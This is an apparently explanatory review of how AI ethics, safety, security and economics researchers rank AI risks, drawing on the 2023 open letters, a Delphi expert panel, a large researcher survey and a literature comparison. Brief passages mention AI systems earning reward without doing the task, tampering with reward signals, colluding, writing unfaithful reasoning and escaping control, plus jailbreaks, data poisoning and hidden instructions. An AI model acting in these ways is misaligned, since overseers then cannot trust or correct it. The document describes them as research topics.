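# AI risks that several disciplines rank highly, and the joint agendas built on them

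## The four research communities and their dispute over AI risk

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race to a future system that its makers can no longer control. Four research communities study most of these risks: AI ethics, AI safety, AI security and the economics of AI. They grew out of different disciplines, publish in different places and disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which risks matter most. But more than one community ranks some hazards highly, including the concentration of power, unreliable AI in critical systems such as hospitals, manipulation, military AI and the loss of workers' bargaining power. Since 2023, researchers have based proposals for joint research and regulation on this overlap, or convergence. Whether these proposals can work depends on exactly what the communities agree about,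 because people who fear the same outcome may attribute it to different causes.

### What each community studies

AI ethics is the study of fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how people come to make and use technologies. In this tradition, harm mostly means injustice that people already suffer, such as a credit score that treats one group worse than another. Ethics researchers look for the cause in institutions and their history as much as in the code, because a model that learns from the records of an unequal society will repeat the inequality on a larger scale. They often gather evidence from the people a system harms, through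 interviews and joint projects. Their two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), both began in 2018.

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could cause harm on a large scale. It began with the question of whether a machine more intelligent than people would stay under human control, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed in the 2000s and early 2010s. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into an engineering agenda with five problems: a system may do damage as a side effect of its task, find a way to earn its reward without doing the task, produce work that people cannot check at the speed and scale required, try something dangerous while it is still learning, or fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. The field's core problem, alignment, is making AI systems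 pursue the goals people intend.

Many of the harms that concern AI safety researchers, including human extinction, lie in the future, so they cannot wait for documented cases. They rely on benchmarks (standard tests with automatic scoring), on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. The field also has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the safety and ethics literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they could take the ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences. For safety, they had to add papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts.

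AI security researchers study attackers who target AI systems or use them as weapons. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) break the field's problems down into an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to steal or subvert it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. An adversary might copy a company's model, slip false examples into its training data, or hide instructions in a text so that an AI assistant follows them. Harm in this field means a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the most persuasive evidence is usually a working attack. Researchers publish such attacks at computer security venues, including a conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning.

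Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, and illustrate the distinction with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, exposes accidental garbling. It is useless against a person who alters the message and then computes a new checksum, so to stop that person the sender needs a secret key. The distinction is less clear for AI. Criminals can use a chatbot to write disinformation without breaking into anything, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks for governments, counts such deliberate misuse under safety.

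Economists study what AI does to wages, growth, markets and public finance. The organisers of a conference at Stanford in September 2025 told contributors to assume that AI on a par with the best human minds exists and to work out what follows in their own specialities (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). The harms in the resulting papers include displaced workers, monopoly profits for AI providers, and an "informational collapse" in which AI passes on other people's information so cheaply that few people still have a reason to produce any. The evidence consists of formal models and labour data. For instance, Manning and Aguirre counted 7.2 million American workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI and who would find it hard to adapt.

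Economists treat even extinction as a question of how much to spend on preventing it. Chad Jones started from the value that economists put on a statistical life and estimated that society should spend more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, with a baseline estimate of around 16%. Such estimates can be no more reliable than the probability of catastrophe they assume. Economists usually circulate their work first as working papers, many through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). One of these, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), lists safety risks and decision-making power among the discipline's nine "Grand Challenges", along with growth and income distribution.

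The communities partly disagree about which evidence is useful. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. They asked how useful various methods would be against four AI risks. Some methods involved human participants, such as testing a remedy on users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Researchers oriented towards social science and technical researchers both favoured the methods with participants, but technical researchers did so by a smaller margin. One technical interviewee thought qualitative findings might be easier to manipulate than numbers, but another, who works in industry, called the numbers on benchmarks "totally arbitrary". The team recruited mainly through one conference meant to bring the fields together, so the gap among researchers in general may well be larger.

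### Hazard, risk and priority

Some of the dispute between these communities comes from using "hazard", "risk" and "priority" interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an icy front step. A risk combines a hazard with the likelihood and severity of the harm. The same ice is a small risk outside an empty holiday house and a large one outside the home of a ninety-year-old who fetches the post every morning. Priority is the decision about what to deal with first. The ninety-year-old's house might also have old wiring, which is far less likely to hurt anyone this winter but could burn the house down. Whether to salt the step or call the electrician first depends on cost, time and how much weight one gives to a rare disaster.

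Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the first two terms to a language model. The hazard is that the model writes biased text that harms some groups more than others. An assessor determines the risk by grading the hazard's severity and likelihood. The severity is critical if the text could lead to injuries or to serious errors about many people, and the likelihood is occasional, meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

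Multiplying a risk's likelihood by its severity gives its expected harm, but that number does not settle which risk should come first. A one-in-ten chance of harming a thousand people and a one-in-a-million chance of harming a hundred million both come to a hundred people harmed on average. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes safety research as broadly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations. It describes ethics research as closer to egalitarian, attending first to the people who already bear the heaviest burdens. An egalitarian will ask whether the thousand are already badly off, while someone who counts future generations will ask whether society could recover from the larger disaster. They can therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders while agreeing on the expected harm.

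### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The dangers listed in the letter ranged from propaganda and job automation to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

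Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, did not welcome the citation. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They traced its priorities to longtermism, the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today. They called that ideology dangerous because it ignored actual harms, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter set priorities that benefited supporters of the institute, which received major funding from the Musk Foundation.

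Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of scientists and executives called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about and that a short text might help. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment were immediate risks that also needed attention.

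The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reports that the center's opaque funding led the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz to speculate that the campaign might be linked to calls for regulation by the executives who had signed. Social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them.

Bristow and colleagues collected the grievances on both sides. Critics from AI ethics describe the safety community as a narrow, privileged group that has captured funding and governments' attention, and that dismisses people who have spent their careers documenting algorithmic harm. They also argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and resort to ridicule, such as calling language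 models "spicy autocorrect". They compare working only on today's harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Roytburg and Miller add a complaint from engineers that a demand for "justice" may be right but still give the person training a model nothing definite to do.

Bristow and colleagues find that a disagreement about probability underlies the insults. Safety researchers generally expect that, if progress continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control. Ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement is factual, so evidence about what AI systems can do should narrow it. The two groups also disagree about whose harm should take priority, and probably no amount of evidence would resolve that.

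### Researchers outside the two camps

The picture of two camps is partly a caricature, and Bristow and colleagues describe the camps mainly to challenge that picture. Open-source developers, regulators, security professionals and researchers outside the rich countries all hold views on AI risk that fit neither stereotype. People also combine supposedly incompatible opinions, and people on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. That may partly reflect who attends a bridging conference, since papers that combine the two fields remain rare.

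Another group, safety engineers, used the word "safety" long before either camp existed. They certify aircraft, medical devices and other machines whose failure can kill. Francis Rhys Ward, in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), describes their method as setting safety requirements for a system, then gathering evidence from tests, formal checks and expert knowledge that the system meets them. Khlaaf, who writes from this tradition, objects to the way AI researchers use its vocabulary. Alignment researchers ask whether a system does what people want, while safety engineers ask whom it might hurt, even when it does exactly that.

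Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross the lane line if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement would follow its instructions but endanger people nearby. An alignment researcher could answer that people want the car not to endanger others, so a fully aligned car would satisfy both requirements. Khlaaf responds that even a well-intentioned specification does not remove the need for a separate risk assessment, because complex systems produce harms that nobody foresaw when writing it. That seems right for any system people can build at present.

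### Four points on which people can agree

People may agree on whether an AI hazard is serious, what causes it, what to do about it, or who should decide. Agreement on one of these points does not imply agreement on the others, as the 2023 letters show in the case of AI-generated false media.

The signatories of the pause letter and Gebru and colleagues both considered this hazard serious, but they disagreed about its cause. The signatories blamed a race between laboratories to build systems that no one can understand or control. Gebru and colleagues blamed the decisions companies make in pursuit of profit, and they objected to any language that shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. The two sides partly agreed on the remedy. Both wanted synthetic media to carry watermarks and other indications of its origin, and both wanted developers to be held responsible for the harm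 their products do. Gebru and colleagues did not ask for a pause, but they did ask companies to disclose their training data, which the signatories had not requested.

Both also refused to leave the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but they disagreed on who should make them. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write the safety rules, and called for new regulators as well. Gebru and colleagues distrusted academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money, and wanted a say for the people most affected by AI systems, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had taken.

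Researchers who agree on a cause can also differ on the remedy. The economist Daron Acemoglu largely agrees with Gebru and colleagues on causes. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) attributes the likely damage to the way companies and governments now use and develop the technology against workers and citizens, and argues that it is not inevitable. He proposes public policy to redirect AI research itself, whereas Gebru and colleagues focus on transparency and the accountability of builders.

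The extinction statement is the narrowest of all. Its signers agreed that a hazard is serious and deserves priority, but did not specify its cause, its remedy or who should have authority over it. Signing the May statement committed them to nothing specific, which is probably why the heads of three competing companies could sign it, although no executive of a major AI company had backed the March letter demanding a pause.

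## What expert surveys show about shared priorities

Nobody who signed the extinction statement had to rank extinction against mass unemployment or automated discrimination. Surveys can collect such rankings, with every participant answering the same questions. An ideal survey for measuring convergence would have researchers in ethics, safety, security and economics rank the same list of hazards, then report each community's ranking separately. The largest recent surveys don't do all of this, and some, such as *Expert Survey* (2025), rank areas of research instead of hazards. They are still the best available evidence on which hazards specialists put first.

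### The Delphi study of 2025

The most detailed ranking comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Nearly all the members had worked on AI risk for at least two years. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk for financial firms.

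The panel assessed 24 categories of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to misaligned AI and the welfare of AI systems. Researchers on an earlier project had created the categories by sorting 1,725 risks collected from 74 frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause within five years. Harm is substantial (level 3) if it kills up to 99 people or costs between $1 million and $100 million. It is severe (level 4) if it kills up to a million people or costs up to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm (level 5) means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparably grave that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

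Mean severity is the average of these levels, weighted by the points each receives. Suppose an expert gives 5 points to negligible harm (level 1), 10 to minor (level 2), 35 to substantial (level 3), 30 to severe (level 4) and 20 to catastrophic (level 5). The mean is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

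Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
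| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

### Why the order of the top five means little

The five means lie within 0.05 of one another on a 1-to-5 scale, and three are identical to two decimal places. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their confidence intervals are too wide to rank the risks. Each interval indicates how far the average might have moved if the team had recruited other experts of the same kind. All five intervals include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. Two averages can differ even when their intervals overlap, and the gap of almost nine percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably real. But these figures don't show whether dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, or power centralisation should come first.

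False information is in the top five despite its lower chance of catastrophe, so its high mean must come from the middle of the scale. An expert who divides the points equally between minor harm and catastrophe gets a mean of 3.5, as does one who divides them equally between substantial and severe harm. If Saeri and colleagues had ranked the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead, false information would have dropped out of the top five, behind misaligned AI and governance failure, to which the panel gave chances of about 17% and 14%. Governance failure is not in the paper's top five, but the University of Queensland (2026), where part of the team works, included it among the experts' "top priorities" when it announced the results.

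The ranking also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and "inequality and unemployment" (11%). A government that expects everyone to adopt these mitigations anyway would have reason to worry more about environmental harm, inequality and unemployment than the first ranking suggests.

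The ranking is also hard to interpret because different people rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. If people who study cyberattacks are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study toxic content, the ranking partly reflects that difference in temperament.

The percentages should be treated with more caution than the ranking. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for AI catastrophes by that date ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though catastrophe was defined there as roughly 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

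Saeri and colleagues also set no standard for agreement on severity. Their consensus rule required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall on the median itself (the supplement puts this second threshold at 50%). They applied it only to who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. For most risks, the experts agreed that users and the public are highly vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible. They gave similarly high responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some panellists disagreed, including one who compared AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" over how likely catastrophe is. They did not ask the experts which remedies would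 work.

### What the panel worried about most

In a separate question, all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Everyone chose from the full list of 24, so differences between groups of raters could not distort this ranking. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts, were each chosen by 21.6%.

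If the 272 experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. The top risk was chosen by 27%, a difference far too large to attribute to chance in a group this size. Still, most experts left it off their lists. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus", which seems right.

Three of these five concerns, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities, are also in the top five by severity. The two rankings can differ widely lower down. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth among the concerns and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture, or that well-publicised risks outside their own speciality come to mind more easily.

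### An open question for AI researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group a simpler question. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer.

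Malicious use came first with 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Power concentration had 3.9%. Existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, had 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. They present the low share who named existential risk, 3.4%, as a corrective to the AI safety field. The data support the first point better than the second. Each person could name only one main worry, so the 3.4% excludes anyone who ranked extinction a close second to misinformation. Similarly, only about 4% named the concentration of power, which doesn't mean the other 96% are unconcerned about it.

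The answers also depended on what respondents expected AI to become. Half of them thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. About 5% of those who held this view named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who rejected it. This fits Bristow and colleagues' observation that much of the disagreement between ethics and safety comes from each side's expectations of AI.

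Few of the people invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey and started it. Only 5.3% finished, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis amount to 4.3% of the invitations. A similar survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8%, so this is normal for the method, but self-selection could be substantial. About 20% of the Delphi team's direct invitations and referrals led to a completed survey, but the team also let experts nominate themselves.

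### Why the two rankings differ

O'Donovan and colleagues' results show how much the form of a question can affect the answers. They also gave the same researchers a list of possible negative impacts and let them tick as many as they liked. The top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But when the researchers had to name a single worry in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Some worries about cybercrime probably fell under "malicious use". Even so, people evidently tick many dangers on a list that they would not have named first without one, and the Delphi experts always worked from a list.

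The studies also asked about different things. The Delphi scale measures harm in deaths, dollars and damage to institutions, but people can worry about harms that are small on all three measures. A programmer may worry more about the job market than about a bioweapon without believing that unemployment will kill more people. The Delphi question also covered only five years, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues set no time limit. Their low figure for existential risk is more striking because respondents could consider the whole century.

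*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced yet another order because it asked where a major AI disaster would come from. Experts and practised forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The Delphi category closest to infrastructure errors, "lack of capability or robustness", is in neither of the Delphi panel's top-five lists.

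Who answers a survey probably affects the results at least as much as the wording does. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues recruited people who write AI papers, many of whom build or apply the technology and have no special interest in its dangers. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who study them or, equally, that only people who are already worried study them.

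Finally, AI systems improved a great deal in the roughly fourteen months between the two surveys. Nobody asked both groups both questions at both dates, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed to the difference.

False information and deliberate misuse of AI rank near the top in both studies. Concentrated power was the second most common concern on the Delphi panel but only the thirteenth in answers to the open question.

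### What the average of a mixed panel can show

The Delphi panel mixed technical researchers, lawyers, policy advisers and ethicists. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives results by field, and the charts in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* break down answers by risk, not by the experts' discipline. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so readers may be able to calculate results by discipline if the files record each expert's field. Without those results, the study cannot show that the disciplines agree, because an average across a mixed panel can hide differences between them.

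The 26.8% who chose weapons and cyberattacks could mean that every discipline chose it at the same rate, or that some were deeply worried and others almost indifferent. For example, if half the panel came from security and safety and half from ethics and economics, rates of 50% in the first half and 3.6% in the second would also average 26.8%.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), and that researchers in companies named jobs more often than those in universities or the public sector. But they did not compare the fields of ethics, safety, security and economics.

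The United Nations' advisory body on AI, formed in October 2023, had commissioned an earlier multidisciplinary exercise, the "AI Risk Global Pulse Check". It printed the responses as an annex to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The United Nations describes the Pulse Check as the most comprehensive global scan of AI risks up to that time. The exercise was part of a consultation with more than 2,000 participants from every region of the world. The Delphi panel was much less global. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America, and only two were from Africa.

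The advisory body's summary names many of the hazards in the later surveys, including disinformation, autonomous weapons, upheaval at work, and the concentration of power and wealth, but it does not rank them. The report also states that it represents "a majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It therefore does not show which hazards any one member, let alone any one discipline, would put first.

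### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose someone obtained a top-five list from each of the four communities, all drawn from the same 24 risks. Some overlap would occur even if every community chose at random. Each risk would have a 5/24 chance of being on any one list and a (5/24)⁴ chance of being on all four. The expected number of risks on all four lists would be 24 × (5/24)⁴, or about 0.05. Chance alone would put at least one risk on all four lists only about once in twenty tries, so finding even one would be good evidence that the lists are not random.

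With a looser standard, the conclusion changes completely:

| Standard for a "shared" hazard | Number expected from four random lists |
|---|---|
| On all four lists | 0.05 |
| On at least three lists | 0.7 |
| On at least two lists | 4.6 |

If four communities chose their priorities at random, four or five hazards would still appear on at least two of their lists. When short lists are the only evidence, a hazard's appearance on two of them is therefore weak evidence of a shared priority. The evidence becomes stronger with each additional community that lists the hazard.

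Real lists, however, are not independent, which makes overlap more likely. Researchers in all four fields read the same newspapers and use the same published frameworks. Bo and colleagues found that many belong to several fields. Members of a Delphi panel also read one another's reasons before they give their final answers. Suppose that publicity had narrowed everyone's attention to the same eight risks, and that each community then picked five of the eight at random. The expected number on all four lists would be 8 × (5/8)⁴, or about 1.2. The lists would usually share a risk or two simply because all four communities had chosen from the same publicized risks.

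Experts' lists of risks can also overlap because the evidence for some hazards is strong and widely known, which is a better reason than publicity. Counting overlaps cannot distinguish the two explanations, so researchers have to look at the reasons experts give.

### One label for three worries

The amount of overlap also depends on how broadly a list defines its categories. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A security researcher might fear that criminals will use AI to write cheap malware, a safety researcher might fear an engineered virus, and an ethics researcher might fear drones that choose their own targets. All three would choose this category and appear to agree, whereas a list with a separate entry for each threat would show no overlap. They would probably still support different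 measures, since neither faster software patches nor a treaty on autonomous weapons would address all three threats.

The effect could be large enough to overturn the panel's main result. Suppose the 26.8% who chose this category, the panel's leading concern, were three equal groups, each with one of these worries. If the category were split into three, about 9% of the panel would choose each worry, which is less than the 11.5% (3/26) expected if experts chose at random from the new list of 26 risks. The true split is unknown, and some experts would have ticked two of the three. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category runs from national weapons programmes to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. They kept it because a longer list would have overburdened people who already had hundreds of ratings to make.

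Categories can also overlap, so one worry can count toward two of them. Saeri and colleagues say an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Both categories are in the top five, and this shared worry may have raised the rank of each.

Narrow categories, by contrast, can make a widespread worry look minor. The Delphi list splits worries about truth into false information, disinformation and loss of consensus reality. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have chosen a single category covering the last two, depending on how many people had picked both. That category would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than about three quarters of the experts who chose disinformation had also chosen loss of consensus reality.

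O'Donovan and colleagues made similar decisions when they sorted the written answers. They counted power concentration (3.9%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and the conduct of technology companies (2.1%) separately, but together these could reach 9.2%, more than misinformation. Existential risk and "alignment and control" together could reach 7.4%, slightly more than jobs. One answer they placed under malicious use named "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", three quite different sources of harm.

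The severity scale has the same weakness. Two experts might both give power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophe when one is imagining a $100 billion loss and the other a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues concede that such a dictatorship may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that defines the catastrophic level.

People comparing priority lists can guard against these effects by counting the overlap twice, once with broad categories and once with narrow ones. A hazard that several communities' lists share under both counts is a much better candidate for real agreement than one they share only under a broad category.

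## What published papers and co-authorship show

Papers show what researchers spend their time on, which a survey of their worries does not record. They are also easier to sort by field than survey panellists, because many conferences and laboratories specialise. The literature can therefore give the separate picture of each community that the Delphi study did not.

Researchers can look for overlap by comparing what papers are about, either by reading and labelling them or by using software to compare their wording. They can also trace connections between authors through citations or co-authorship. Citations are plentiful but ambiguous. For example, a citation count would have recorded the pause letter's reference to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as a link between safety and ethics. Co-authorship is better evidence of cooperation, since co-authors have at least agreed on a text.

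### How Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,550 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers collected by July 2025. They worked only from titles and abstracts. Using software that groups papers by vocabulary, they listed 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two researchers then gave each paper up to three labels, first from its own field's list and later from both lists combined. They counted an overlap when, for example, an ethics paper received a label from the safety list.

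One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have chosen differently. Some labels on the two lists are also nearly identical, such as "unreliability of AI benchmarks" on the ethics list and "benchmark inflation and reproduction crises" on the safety list. An ethics paper about a flawed benchmark could receive either label, but only the safety label would count as an overlap.

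The safety collection also seems to contain a lot of ordinary machine learning research. Its most common label, "suboptimal modeling choices" (282 papers), describes a problem anyone building a model might have. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use *Consistency Models*, which introduces a faster way to generate images, as their example of safety work on malicious deepfakes. A stricter selection would probably make safety research look less technical and perhaps closer to ethics.

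### The seven shared categories

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually with different interests:

| Shared category | Main interest in ethics | Main interest in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that people can understand and act on | How a model works inside, so that engineers can monitor and control it |
| Misspecified requirements | Misunderstandings between people and AI systems, and biases that emerge in use | Designs based on a poor grasp of how a system works or should work |
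| Benchmarks and reproducibility | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and loss of control |
| Governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Data transparency | The origin of training data, including copyrighted or abusive material | The effect of training data on what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Distribution shift (conditions that differ from the training data) | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
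| Malicious use | Unethical commands to robots and, more recently, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other attacks |

Ethics and safety researchers both work on interpretability, but they may want different explanations. If a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, an ethics researcher might want it to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her debts had been $2,000 lower. A safety researcher might want to trace which parts of the network produced the decision. The applicant couldn't use that trace, and the advice about her debts wouldn't show whether the model has learned a goal its makers did not intend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly describe ethics researchers as wanting explanations so that someone can be held to account after a failure, and safety researchers as wanting them to prevent the failure.

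The two fields also share some methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the most striking overlap in techniques for learning what people value and building it into AI systems. Both fields also use counterfactual explanations, like the one about the applicant's debts. But in 290 papers, researchers involve affected communities in designing fairer systems, an approach almost absent from safety research. Only safety researchers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

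### Risks that only one field studies

Ethics researchers do almost all the work on several risks, including the unequal effects of climate damage, software that manages workers, the collection of personal data without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. They also study the gap between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is.

Safety researchers are nearly alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves, collude with one another, or write out reasoning that does not reflect how they reached an answer. The same is true of mesa-optimisation, in which a model develops its own objective during training, and of tampering with the reward signal a system learns from.

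These lists fit the picture of two camps better than the seven shared categories do. Most of the ethics risks are things institutions do to people with AI, while most of the safety risks are things AI systems might do by themselves.

### Why the shared categories differ from the survey results

The seven categories overlap little with the five risks that Saeri and colleagues' panel rated most severe: dangerous capabilities, an AI race, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Malicious use overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, and governance has some connection with an AI race because both involve the lack of global coordination. The other five categories have no direct counterpart among the panel's top five.

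Researchers have written few papers about some of the hazards that rank highest in surveys. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 40 papers on new or more effective cyberattacks, 21 on the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and 20 on political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups. They found only 15 on wages and job losses and eight on political misinformation from language models, compared with 843 on bias in automated decisions.

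Narrow labels make some risks look more neglected than they are. The count of eight understates the attention paid to false information, because another 127 papers deal with the erosion of civic discourse and social justice, and 85 with damage to communities' shared knowledge. The 75 papers on corporate capture of regulation are also relevant to the concentration of power.

Much of the remaining difference probably arises because survey questions are about harms, whereas most of the seven categories are weaknesses that can lead to many different harms. If a hospital replaces its scanners and its diagnostic model starts to miss tumours, the problem might be described in a paper as distribution shift and listed in a survey under unreliable AI. Some hazards are also easier to study. A doctoral student can show in a few months that a benchmark is flawed, but cannot run an experiment on coups.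 The number of papers on a hazard is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers fear it, though a better one to where both fields already have people who could work together.

### The drift of safety papers towards ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used software to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

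cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

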